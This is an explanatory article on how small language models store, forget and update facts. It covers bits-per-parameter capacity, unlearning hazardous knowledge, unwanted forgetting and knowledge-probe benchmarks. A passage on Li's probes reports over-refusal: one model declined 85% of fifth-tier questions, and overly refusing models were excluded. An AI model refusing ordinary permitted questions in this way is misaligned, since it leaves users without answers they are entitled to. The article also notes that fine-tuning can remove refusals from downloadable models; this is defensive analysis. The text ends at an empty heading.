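# What small language models retain, forget and update under a limited parameter budget

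## Retaining, forgetting and updating knowledge in a small model

A language model is a computer program that continues text by repeatedly computing how likely each possible continuation is. Chatbots, phone assistants and coding tools all work this way. Anything the model can tell a user about the world without looking it up must be stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A small model has far fewer parameters than the models that run in data centres, so its developers must decide sooner what it should store, what it should leave out and how it can take in new information. These decisions affect safety, because an assistant may give the wrong dose of a medicine if training overwrote the right one, or give working instructions for a poison if nobody removed them.

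### How a model comes to store knowledge

A model handles text as tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. The model stores a row of numbers, called an embedding, for each token, and a stack of layers turns these numbers into a probability for each possible next token. Both the embeddings and the layers consist of parameters. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes each parameter as one number that the computer must keep in working memory. At the common precision of 16 bits, a billion parameters take up two gigabytes.

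A model's parameter budget is fixed before training starts, and everything the model learns has to share it, including the embeddings for its vocabulary. *Introducing Gemma 3 270M* describes a very small Google model that uses 170 million of its 270 million parameters for embeddings, leaving 100 million for the layers. Capacity is the most information that a model of a given size can store, and researchers usually express it in bits per parameter.

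Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, which measures the model's error in predicting the next token. For a single token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Suppose a text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra", with "Canberra" as one token. If the model gave it a probability of 1/2, the loss is −log₂(1/2), or 1 bit. At a probability of 1/16 the loss is 4 bits, and at a probability of 1 it is zero. The training software averages the loss over a batch of text, calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the average, makes all those changes at once and moves on to the next batch. This procedure doesn't assign any fact its own parameters, so a step that makes "Canberra" more likely also changes parameters that thousands of other predictions depend on. Most of the forgetting described below starts with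 this overlap.

Developers train models in stages, starting with pretraining, which uses by far the most text. Liquid AI, a company that builds models for phones and laptops, pretrained its LFM3-1.7B on 22 trillion tokens, according to its announcement *Introducing LFM3* (2026). That is about 13,000 tokens for each of the model's 1.7 billion parameters, so the model cannot hold its training text word for word. It retains whatever helped to lower the loss. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller, chosen body of text, in this case 1.75 trillion tokens of conversations, worked reasoning and records of software use. Liquid AI followed that with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes it more likely to produce answers like those that score well.

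### What counts as small

No agreed line separates small models from large ones. *Towards a Small Language Model Lifecycle Framework* (2025) notes that definitions vary and that some stop at one billion parameters, while *Less Is More* (2026), which describes building small models into a mobile app, puts the usual limit at three billion. The position paper *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to serve one person, which in 2025 included most models below ten billion parameters. A ceiling of roughly ten billion is a sensible convention, but The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) applied the label to a model of 30 billion, on the grounds that it runs on a home computer with a single graphics processor. A model's parameter count is therefore more informative than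 the label "small", especially as researchers often study memory and forgetting in models with well under a billion parameters.

Three families show the range of small models in late 2026. The first is represented by LFM3-1.7B. *Introducing Olmicro* describes the second, five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters that Ai2, a non-profit research institute, built and released for studying how models learn. The third is Google DeepMind's Gemma 4, whose two smallest sizes, E2B and E4B, are also the foundation of Google's next on-device model for Android phones (The Next Web, 2026).

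The "E" in the Gemma names E2B and E4B stands for "effective". E2B has 2.3 billion effective parameters but 5.1 billion with embeddings, because each layer has its own large embedding table, which the model uses only for quick look-ups. E4B has 4.5 billion, or 8 billion with embeddings, and Liquid AI lists it as an 8-billion model when comparing it with its own models. Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion parameters but activates only 1 to 4 billion at a time, according to a report by The Information that MacRumors relayed in *Apple Exploring Ways to Run Much Larger AI Models Directly on iPhones* (2026). The active count matters most for speed, but the total is the natural starting point for judging how much knowledge a model can store, since parameters unused for one question may hold the answer to the next.

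### Facts, skills and safety behaviour

A fact links particular things, such as Canberra and Australia, or two medicines that a patient should not combine. Reasoning alone rarely produces a fact, so a model must either have it in its parameters or find it in the text it has been given. A skill applies to material the model has never seen, as when it translates a sentence or extracts the date from an email. The distinction between facts and skills is blurred, because some tasks need both. Growing a virus in a laboratory takes facts about the virus and skill in fixing a failed procedure, and much of the knowledge that worries developers combines the two in this way.

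Safety behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request, is trained and is distinct from what a model knows. A model can store the recipe for a nerve agent and refuse to print it, or lack the recipe and confidently produce a wrong one. Google DeepMind addressed both behaviour and knowledge in Gemma 4. It filtered child sexual abuse material and certain personal data out of the training data, then tested the finished models for dangerous and hateful output while trying to keep unjustified refusals low. It also warns users that the models "are not knowledge bases" and may produce wrong or outdated statements. The pretraining text ends in January 2025, about fifteen months before the release, so some of what the models stored was already out of date when they were released.

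### Two kinds of forgetting

Hazardous knowledge is knowledge that a developer wants absent from a model because it could help someone cause serious harm. Deliberate forgetting means preventing the model from learning this knowledge or removing it afterwards. The case for doing this, rather than only training the model to refuse, is strongest for models whose parameters anyone can download. Liquid AI advertises that a single graphics processor is enough to fine-tune any LFM3 model, and someone who fine-tunes away a refusal can use the knowledge already in the model. If the knowledge is missing, they have to supply it. This makes misuse harder but not impossible. LFM3-1.7B can take in 256,000 tokens at once, about the length of a thick textbook, so someone who already has the relevant documents can paste them in.

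Unwanted forgetting is the loss of knowledge or safety behaviour as a side effect of training or compression. Researchers often call it catastrophic forgetting, although the loss may be partial and easy to miss. For example, a clinic that fine-tunes a model on its billing records may find months later that the model has become worse at French or now answers requests it used to refuse. Testing the model only on billing questions would not reveal either change.

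The two kinds of forgetting are hard to separate in practice, because removing one piece of knowledge from shared parameters tends to disturb related knowledge. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) also distinguish "functional forgetting", where losing something helps a model learn or adapt. They note that this benefit is not evidence that a particular target has been removed.

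### An assistant on a phone

Suppose a hypothetical assistant with one billion parameters runs offline on a phone. Its developer wants it to retain knowledge of first aid and common medicines, and the ability to converse in two languages. It should not contain laboratory methods for making a virus spread more easily. The developer also wants to update it every few months with new facts, such as a warning that a popular painkiller is dangerous with a new blood thinner.

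The developer begins with the virus methods, training the model to do badly on texts that contain them. Those texts share vocabulary and much of their biology with texts about vaccines, so the assistant's answers about vaccines become vague. The developer then fine-tunes the model on a few thousand recent medical articles, and it learns the new warning. But every training step also changes parameters that carried older dosages, and the batches contain no examples that would restore them. Some of the articles discuss virology, so part of the removed material may return. The articles also contain no refusals, so the model's tendency to refuse may weaken. Finally, the developer shrinks the model to save memory, which can change any of this knowledge or behavior again.

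The update may have made the model forget the old dosages because the training steps were too large or because the articles left those dosages out. A model ten times the size could have forgotten them for the same reasons, so the loss does not show that a billion parameters were too few. One check is to repeat the update with the older facts mixed in. If the model then retains both old and new facts, it had enough capacity and the method was at fault. If the model loses an old fact for each one added, however the developer arranges the training, and a larger model given the same text does not, a shortage of capacity becomes the better explanation.

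### Where a developer can act

Developers can first influence what a model knows before training, when they choose its data. They can add more text about important facts or remove selected material, which is called data filtering. They have to decide early, because changing the data after the model has trained on trillions of tokens means repeating an expensive training run.

A developer can also train a model so that chosen knowledge collects in designated parameters, then later delete those parameters and leave the rest unchanged. This method, called knowledge localization, counteracts the way ordinary training tends to spread knowledge throughout the model.

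Changes made after training take less compute, and there are more kinds of them. Unlearning alters a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the aim as removing the influence of specific training data while preserving performance on the rest. Knowledge editing replaces one association with another, such as when a country has a new prime minister. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes what a model stores, whether or not anyone intends it to.

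Compression is usually the last step. Pruning deletes parameters, while quantization stores each one with fewer bits, which rounds it to a coarser value. The Indian Express reported that Meta cut Muse Glimmer's memory use from over 55 gigabytes to under 20 by storing each parameter in about 4 bits. PrismML, a start-up, reports in *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) that it shrank a 27-billion-parameter model from roughly 54 gigabytes to 3.9, small enough for a recent iPhone, by using 1.125 bits per parameter. Distillation trains one model, often a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of another, so whoever selects those outputs is choosing the imitating model's training data.

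The remaining option, known as delegation, is to keep some knowledge outside the model and have the model call a database or a larger model when it needs a fact. Outside storage makes a record easy to correct or delete. It also means checking a second place, because, as Xu and colleagues stress, deleting a record from a store does not show that its influence is gone from the rest of the system.

Many products use a separate filter to screen questions and answers. The filter doesn't change the model's parameters, and anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter. Google DeepMind tested Gemma 4 without such filters, so the results reflect the model's own behaviour.

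### How to tell whether a model has forgotten

Tests of deliberate forgetting use a forget set, which contains what the model should no longer know, and a retain set, which contains what it should still handle well. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) uses standard splits in which the forget set makes up 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. In the simplest case, the two sets together make up the whole training text, and success can be defined exactly by comparison with a new model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Xu and colleagues define unlearning as exact if the altered model's parameters follow the same probability distribution as the retrained model's, taking the randomness of training into account. This is a much stronger result than the two models agreeing on a list of questions.

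Researchers can seldom list every document from which a model learned hazardous knowledge, such as virology, and a convenient forget set may omit some of them. They then have to use a sample of documents or questions to represent the whole. Xu and colleagues set three conditions for claiming removal on such evidence: the target has little remaining influence, the model retains enough ability, and everything else changes only to a limited extent.

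Many of these tests are multiple-choice exams, because a computer can mark them. With four options, blind guessing scores 25% on average, so results are compared with that chance level. A pure guesser will usually score between about 16% and 34% on 100 questions, and between about 22% and 28% on 1,000. A fall from 60% to 27% on a long test therefore looks like complete forgetting, but it may have another cause.

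A model that knows the answer to 80% of the questions but refuses to answer seven in ten of them will score 24% if refusals count as errors. A model so damaged that it always answers "B" will score about 25%, on virology and geography alike, if the right answers are evenly spread over the letters. Small models also often get the format wrong. *Less Is More* describes models that wrap a correct answer in stray formatting or break off halfway, and an automatic marker can easily count either as a lack of knowledge. Ai2 mentions that the largest model in Pythia, a research suite from 2023, scores around chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. That score doesn't show that the model knows none of the facts in the exam.

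Some of these explanations are easy to check. Researchers can detect refusals and broken formatting by reading the answers, or by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the four options, regardless of what it writes. Testing the model on the retain set and some ordinary text reveals general damage. These checks can't show whether the knowledge is gone or just hard to reach, so researchers use a relearning test, in which they retrain the model on forgotten material and measure how much training it takes for the knowledge to return. The result means little without a comparison model that never saw the material. If the comparison model needs thousands of examples and the treated model needs twenty, most of the knowledge was still there. A stricter version retrains the model on half of the forgotten facts and tests it on the other half. If the two halves are independent, correct answers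 about the second half must come from knowledge the model still stored.

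## Measuring how many facts a model can store

To attribute a lost fact to limited capacity, a developer needs to know roughly how much the model could have stored. This is hard to measure with ordinary text, because nobody knows how many bits of fact a web page contains, and a model can often answer correctly by making a sensible guess. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided both problems by training models on descriptions of invented people. They chose each person's details at random, so they knew exactly how much there was to learn.

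### Counting bits with invented people

Answering a yes-or-no question takes one bit if both answers are equally likely. Three such answers can identify one of eight options, and in general, identifying one of n equally likely options takes log₂(n) bits. The information about one invented person, excluding the name, adds up as follows.

| Detail | Equally likely options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
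| Date of birth | 67,200 (12 months × 28 days × 200 years) | 16.04 |
| City of birth | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Subject studied | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| City of work | 1 (the employer determines it) | 0.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

Each biography has a sentence giving the person's city of work, but this adds nothing to the total because the city is always where their employer has its headquarters. Once a model has stored the headquarters locations of the 263 employers, it can work out the city for everyone.

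A program then turns each person into a short English paragraph. It picks one of 50 sentence patterns for each detail and shuffles the sentences, so the same paragraph almost never appears twice in training. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on sets of 10,000 to 10 million people. The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters and used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with small updates.

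The loss shows how much a model has learned. A model that knows nothing about someone's date of birth spreads its probability over all 67,200 dates, for a loss of 16.04 bits. If it has narrowed the choice to four dates, the loss is 2 bits, so it has stored the other 14.04. Allen-Zhu and Li add up the loss on the tokens that carry facts and ignore the rest, since predicting the words "was born on" takes no knowledge of the person. For N people and a model with P parameters, the number of bits stored per parameter is

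R = N × [(log₂ N₀ − L_name) + (47.6 − L_value)] / P

where N₀ is the number of possible names, 160 million, and the two L terms are the average remaining losses, in bits, on a person's name and details. Even a perfect model can't know whose biography comes next, so L_name never falls below log₂ N. With 10 million people, this leaves only 4 bits to learn per name.

A counting argument connects this score to the parameters. A memory with only 2ᵏ possible states can represent at most 2ᵏ different sets of people. If a model can reproduce whichever random set it trained on, its parameters must hold at least as many bits as the set contains. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for models that have learned the facts only partly.

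When Allen-Zhu and Li gave a model of fixed size facts about more and more people, the number of bits it stored rose, then levelled off at about twice the number of parameters. The best models of every size reached at least 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Models whose data came to 1.8 bits per parameter or less learned nearly all of it. Allen-Zhu and Li measured the plateau of 2 bits per parameter and do not derive it from theory. It barely moved when they varied the number of details per person from 1 to 50, or the number of possible values for each detail from 10 to 10,000.

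Reciting a biography is less useful than answering a question about it, so the researchers also fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half the people and tested them on the other half. The models answered nearly as well as they had recited, and only those at the storage limit lost accuracy, by a factor of 1.2. To answer this well, the models had to be trained on biographies that described each person in varied wording. When each person had a single fixed paragraph, the models still stored slightly under 2 bits per parameter, but earlier work by the same researchers had found that models trained this way can use almost none of that knowledge to answer questions.

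### Training time, precision and design

Models reached 2 bits per parameter only after 1,000 exposures, meaning that each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, in some wording. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter and still had spare capacity, since further training on the same facts would roughly double what they held. A model can therefore lack facts because training repeated them too few times, even if the model looks small for its task.

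Rounding the parameters from 16 bits to 8 after training had a negligible effect on how much a model stored, even for models at their limit, whereas rounding to 4 bits cut capacity from about 2 bits of fact per parameter to 0.7. At these rates, 8-bit parameters would fit the most facts into a phone's limited memory. One gigabyte holds 500 million parameters at 16 bits, a billion at 8 bits or 2 billion at 4 bits, which would store about 1 billion, 2 billion and 1.4 billion bits of fact respectively. The 4-bit result comes from one rounding tool applied after training, and Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a good 4-bit model may need the rounding built into its training.

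A model's design affected how quickly it learned facts but hardly changed how much it could eventually hold, which depended more on its size. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, GPT-2, the newer LLaMA and Mistral designs, and versions of GPT-2 without MLP layers all stored close to 2 bits per parameter. MLP layers process each token separately, and researchers often regard them as a model's fact store. After 100 exposures, LLaMA and Mistral stored up to 1.3 times less than GPT-2 because their more elaborate MLP layers are harder to train, and removing GPT-2's MLP layers reduced its storage by a factor of more than 1.5.

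A mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many parallel blocks, stored nearly as much as an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters. With 32 blocks per layer, it used 8.8% of its parameters for each token, yet its capacity fell only by a factor of 1.3. This supports estimating how much such models can store from their total parameter count.

### Junk data and source labels

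Web text contains a lot that is useless for a model to learn, such as the serial numbers of random products. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven-eighths of the training text with biographies from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared at most once. The model still trained on each person in the useful data 100 times, but it stored about one-twentieth as much about them as it did without the junk.

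The junk slowed the learning of everything else rather than using up space, since the models learned almost nothing from it. The shortfall, still measured against 100 exposures without junk, shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 3 with 300 exposures, and to 1.3 with 1,000. When the junk seven-eighths repeatedly described the same 1,000 people, the models stored as much about the useful people as they did without junk.

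Allen-Zhu and Li also found a remedy that takes much less compute than longer training. They put one special token in front of every useful biography, which cut the loss of capacity at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2 and eliminated it at 300. They compare the token to a domain name such as wikipedia.org at the start of a web page, and conclude that a model can identify sources rich in facts without being told which they are, and learn more from them. The label probably lets the model process the two kinds of text differently, so that training on junk disturbs fewer of the associations it needs for useful text, but the experiments don't establish this. They also used one clean label for all the good data, whereas a real domain usually contains both good and bad pages.

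### Why random text gives a higher figure

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured capacity with random tokens instead of facts or English text. Each training sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Every token carries log₂(2,048) = 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704 bits, and nothing in one sequence helps predict another. They trained GPT-2-style models on larger and larger sets, subtracted the remaining loss from the total information, and took the highest result for each model as its capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at 25.1 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Across the models, capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

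Precision again made little difference. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones took twice the memory but raised the average by only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

The random-text models had only 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Morris and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but on web text, to test predictions of how well an outsider could tell whether a given text had been in the training data. This should get harder as the data outgrow the model's capacity. Six predictions for the larger models missed the measured scores by 0.4 to 9.3 points, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. This gives some indirect support for applying the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter to models of normal size, but the researchers did not measure capacity directly in models that large.

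The capacities of 3.6 and 2 bits per parameter are compatible because the two experiments count different things. Allen-Zhu and Li count facts that a model can produce in varied wording, but not the grammar and sentence patterns it also has to store. Morris and colleagues count everything in the text, since all of it is random. Their models also saw each item far more often. A million training steps of 2,048 sequences each make about 2 billion presentations, so each sequence in a set of 36,000 appears about 57,000 times, compared with 1,000 for an invented person. Neither group tested how much of the gap comes from this repetition and how much from the material. Both figures are also lower limits on what the parameters could hold, because ordinary training finds good settings for them but not the best possible ones.

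For a developer who wants an assistant to answer questions, 2 bits is the more relevant figure, and it is an optimistic one.

### What a billion parameters would hold

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with one billion parameters holds 2 billion bits, or 250 megabytes. Each biography takes 47.6 bits without the name, so the model could hold about 42 million biographies, or about 40 million with names included. The table applies the same calculation to the other conditions that Allen-Zhu and Li tested. Their largest model had half a billion parameters, so every row is an extrapolation.

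| Training and storage | Bits per parameter | Biographies in a billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures, 16-bit or 8-bit | 2 | 42 million |
| 1,000 exposures, rounded to 4-bit | 0.7 | 15 million |
| 100 exposures | 1 | 21 million |
| 100 exposures, seven-eighths junk, useful text labelled | 0.5 | 11 million |
| 100 exposures, seven-eighths junk, no labels | 0.05 | 1 million |

A model with one billion parameters can store facts about 1 million to 42 million people, depending on the training data and how the developer stores the trained model.

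Real text is harder to convert, partly because the capacity needed to store a fact depends on what the model already knows. Facts also overlap, as the employers and their cities did. In web text, some facts appear a million times and others once, so no single exposure figure applies to them all. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) therefore predicts factual recall from both model size and topic frequency. Languages and skills also take up part of the parameter budget.

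Large extrapolations depend heavily on such assumptions. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model, with room for 14 billion bits, could hold all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. They estimate that this text contains 20.5 billion words, so it would have to average less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word, which they believe but did not measure. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate that memorizing Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about 1,000 billion parameters. The two estimates involve different material and different training. The models behind the Wikidata estimate went through their facts 50 to 200 times, although recall was still improving at up to 1,000 passes.

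### Testing the idea on released models

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) examines whether size limits the knowledge of models that companies release, which experiments with invented people can't show. It uses 1,400 questions whose answers a model can't work out. Many are about the year an institution was founded. Others require the model to give a named computer scientist's field and one piece of their work. A model can guess that a university was probably founded after 1500, but choosing among the remaining 500 or so years still takes about 9 bits.

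Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of difficulty using six "landmark" models, from one with half a billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For example, a question belongs to the third tier if the third landmark gets it right and the next smaller one does not. The seventh tier contains the questions that all six got wrong. A model's score is its average accuracy over the tiers.

Across 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1,600 billion parameters, the score rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. On the fitted line, a model with one billion parameters scores about 24% and one with ten billion scores about 40%. Size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. When Li left each model out of the fit in turn and estimated its size from its score, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the published size. Among mixture-of-experts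 models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number active at a time, which is consistent with the biography experiments.

Between 2023 and 2026, small models became much better at reasoning but did not learn noticeably more obscure facts. For models of a given size, scores on GPQA Diamond, an exam of hard science questions that demands a lot of reasoning, rose by about 2 points a month, while scores on Li's questions stayed practically flat.

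The first version of the study, from April 2026, had serious faults. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran its code in *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* and found that it raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This inflated the scores of small models, which guess wrongly more often. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, many because several researchers shared a name. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5.5, but correcting both faults cut the estimate from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and that the method could not reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version drops the penalty for wrong answers and removes 89 questions, but its estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1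 trillion.

The results for models of known size are more robust. Sturb and LawrenceC tried to disprove the finding about release dates in several ways, such as comparing only models from the same vendor, and it held each time. But the revised version still has other weaknesses. Li excluded models that refused excessively or that later training had damaged, which makes the fit look tighter than it would be for an arbitrary model. Refusals also lower the scores of the models Li kept. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51% and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73%, but Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the fifth-tier questions, while 3.7 Sonnet declined only 15%.

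The test's design also produces part of the neat relationship. From the smallest landmark model to the fifth, each is 4 to 15 times the size of the one before, and every tier counts equally, so a model tends to gain about one tier for each such increase in size. The slope of the line therefore can't confirm a figure of 2 bits per parameter. However, the design doesn't guarantee that models from 19 vendors will fall so close to the same line.

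The line also doesn't show that small models are full. The hard questions are about facts that appear rarely in training text, perhaps far fewer than 100 times, and a larger model may learn more from each appearance. Li cites a 2024 experiment in which models with 7 billion parameters learned facts markedly more effectively than models with 1 billion. A small model's low score could come from learning less from each appearance, from a shortage of space, or from both. Repeating the rare facts more often in training would help distinguish these explanations.

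### Does extra computation add storage?

Letting a model reason in writing before it answers gives it more computation without adding parameters. Li found that this raised scores by an average of 2.3 points across 30 comparisons, with most of the benefit in the middle difficulty tiers and none in the hardest. This pattern suggests that reasoning helps a model find facts it has stored but can't reliably recall. However, reasoning also made some models refuse more often, which complicates the comparison.

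Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this question more directly in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. A looped model passes its input through the same stack of layers several times before it predicts the next token, so it does more computation without more parameters. Their looped models, called Ouro, have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and matched ordinary models of 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks. If benchmark scores measured stored knowledge, looping would have roughly tripled the capacity of each parameter.

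Zhu and colleagues found that running a model's layers repeatedly did not noticeably increase how much it could store. They trained pairs of models with 1 million to 40 million parameters on invented biographies of up to 500,000 people, with 1,000 exposures per person. The two models in each pair were the same size, but one ran its layers once and the other ran them four times. Both stored about 2 bits per parameter.

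Looping did help models combine what they had stored. In one task, a model had to work out a nested arithmetic expression modulo 23 (keeping only the remainder after division by 23) and give the answer without writing any steps. The model needed to know only the rules for adding, subtracting and multiplying such numbers, but it had to carry out many operations in the right order. On the longest problems, a two-layer model got 7.5% right when it ran its layers once and 78% when it ran them six times. An ordinary model with twelve separate layers, which does as much computation as the six-loop model but has more parameters, got 35%. Looped models also needed fewer examples to learn to answer questions that chain several facts together, such as who taught the instructor of a given person.

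Zhu and colleagues compared storage only in models with up to 40 million parameters and did not repeat the comparison on Ouro. Ouro's results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, are consistent with its findings, because extra loops raised scores considerably in subjects that depend on reasoning but only slightly in those that depend on knowledge.

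## Which knowledge small models lose first

A model's capacity limits how much it can store, but doesn't determine what it will lack when its training text contains more than that. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that small models miss rare and complex material first, even material they could learn if it were more common in their training data.

### Ranking features by usefulness

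Huang and colleagues begin with a model simple enough to analyse exactly. Its input is a list of 1,024 random numbers, and it has to learn 32 tasks, each of which depends on certain combinations of those numbers, called features. The model first compresses the input to N numbers, where N is its width, and a separate output stage for each task then calculates the answer from them. No two tasks share a feature, so the model has room for N features in total.

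A feature's strength is the amount by which the error on its task falls if the model keeps the feature. Its utility also takes into account how often the task occurs:

utility = task frequency × feature strength

The model's average loss is the sum of the utilities of the features it leaves out. If it kept a feature with a utility of 0.05 and left out one with 0.08, swapping them would lower the loss by 0.03. Once the model holds the N features with the highest utilities, no swap can lower the loss. Huang and colleagues prove that blending several features into one number doesn't lower it either.

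Suppose there are only two tasks, one common and one rare, and each has four features with strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16. The table gives the utilities when the rare task makes up 8% of the data and when it makes up 11%.

| Strength | Common task (92%) | Rare task (8%) | Common task (89%) | Rare task (11%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.920 | 0.080 | 0.890 | 0.110 |
| 1/4 | 0.230 | 0.020 | 0.223 | 0.028 |
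| 1/9 | 0.102 | 0.009 | 0.099 | 0.012 |
| 1/16 | 0.058 | 0.005 | 0.056 | 0.007 |

At 8%, the three highest utilities all belong to the common task, so a model of width 3 learns nothing about the rare one. A model of width 4 also learns the first rare feature, because its utility of 0.080 is higher than the last common feature's 0.058. Increasing the width from 3 to 4 therefore removes about 70% of the error on the rare task. At 11%, the first rare feature has a utility of 0.110, so a model of width 3 learns it instead of the third common feature.

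If the strengths continue in this pattern, a model of width N learns its first rare feature when the rare task's share of the data exceeds 1/(N² + 1). This threshold is 20% at width 2, 10% at width 3 and about 1% at width 10. A developer can therefore get the model to learn the rare task either by widening the model or by adding more examples of the task.

Utility here measures only how much a feature lowers the average loss. A warning that two medicines are dangerous together may be vital to a patient, but it has low utility if it rarely appears in the training text.

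Huang and colleagues trained models of many widths on the 32 tasks, and the error on each task closely matched the prediction from the ranking. Only sufficiently wide models learned a task that made up 0.25% of the examples. Most runs lasted 100,000 steps, but extending some to a million steps didn't help the models learn tasks that ranked too low for their width. When they also made some tasks more complex by spreading the signal over more features, utility still predicted the order of learning, but frequency alone no longer did.

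The idea that models learn material in order of usefulness predates Huang and colleagues' study. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) summarizes a 2023 theory by Michaud and colleagues in which a model with room for N skills learns the N most frequent ones. Huang and colleagues rank material by feature strength as well as frequency and, more importantly, add an account of what happens during training to material that ranks too low.

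### How frequent tasks overwrite rare ones

Each rare example changes a small model's parameters, but the frequent examples that follow undo the change before the next rare one arrives. Huang and colleagues call this an "update-and-forget" loop.

They illustrate it with a single neuron that can align with a common task, a rare task or a mixture of the two. A training step on a rare example turns the neuron slightly towards the rare task, and each step on a common example turns it back. After G common steps, the fraction of the original turn that remains is approximately

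e^(−2ηG)

where η is the size of a training step. If η is 0.01, about 37% remains after 50 common steps, 14% after 100 and less than 1% after 250. If the rare task returns only every 250 steps, the neuron has to start almost from scratch each time. In a simulation with two neurons, one specialized in the common task and the other in the rare task, which made up 10% of the examples.

Extra width helps larger models for the same reason. Common examples change a model only to the extent that it still makes errors on them. Huang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the strength of these changes, proportional to the square root of the common-task signal the model has yet to capture. If a wider model reduces that remaining signal to a hundredth, the limit falls to a tenth. The model can then retain part of what it learned from one rare example until the next one appears.

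Whether the model keeps the rare feature in the long run depends on the same utility ranking as before. In the example with a rare task at 8%, a batch of rare examples may briefly push a model of width 3 towards the first rare feature. But the third common feature has a higher utility, so further training restores the common feature. At width 4, the weakest common feature has a lower utility than the rare feature and can't displace it.

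To separate the effect of forgetting from that of frequency, the researchers withheld the rare task for between 64 and 1,280 steps, then added enough examples in a single batch to keep the overall proportion of rare examples the same. Longer gaps reduced what models of every width learned, but the reduction was far larger in narrow models. With a gap of 1,280 steps, narrow models learned some of the rare task from each of these batches and forgot nearly all of it before the next, while wide models built on what they had retained.

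### Tests on language models

Random numbers are a poor substitute for text, so Huang and colleagues repeated the main tests with Ai2's OLMo design. They trained models labelled 4M, 20M, 300M, 1B and 4B, whose actual sizes range from 7 million to 4.7 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining text. They added examples of two artificial tasks that the models were unlikely to encounter elsewhere in the text.

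Both tasks use 100 random tokens, to which the researchers assigned hidden values from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens precede a label token that shows whether the first has the lower value. For instance, "address analyze pony" means that "address" has a lower value than "analyze", because "pony" is the label for true. In the modular addition task, the third token's value is the last two digits of the sum of the first two, so tokens with values 70 and 45 precede the one with value 15. Each task has 10,000 examples, and the researchers kept half of them to test whether a model had worked out the hidden values and the rule or had only memorized its training examples.

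The researchers varied how often the tasks appeared, from about a thousand examples per batch to one example every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies and could apply them to the unseen examples. Only the larger models passed the test on modular addition, and only when the task appeared often enough.

The effect of model size depended on how often the inserted task appeared in training. At 10 to 100 examples per batch, models of different sizes with equal loss on ordinary text also had about equal loss on the task, though the larger models reached a given loss with less data. At one example per batch, or one in about 4 million tokens, the smaller models stopped improving on the task one after another, while the larger ones continued. Even at this frequency, a full run contains about 50,000 examples, enough to show each of the 5,000 training examples ten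 times on average.

The researchers then repeated the gap test, inserting one comparison example in every batch, 10 in every tenth batch, and so on up to 100 in every hundredth, so that every run contained the same number of examples. Short gaps made almost no difference, but longer ones raised the loss on the task. Because only the spacing changed, this is the most direct evidence in the language-model tests that forgetting between appearances impairs learning.

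They also looked for the interference directly. For each batch, they calculated the gradient, the direction in which training would change the parameters, and compared it with the direction that would most improve the comparison task. Their similarity measure is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. They applied it to first-layer neurons that had a large effect on the task, and calculated the contribution of ordinary text separately.

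In the 1B model, the gradient from ordinary text was almost unrelated to the task, with an average similarity of 0.00008 and a spread of 0.02. In the 20M model, the average was 0.10 with a spread of 0.09, and the similarity varied widely from batch to batch. Huang and colleagues attribute this variation to chance collisions, in which ordinary text changes neurons that the task needs. This fits the theory, but they did not test whether suppressing the collisions would let the small model learn the task.

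### What size limits and what the data decide

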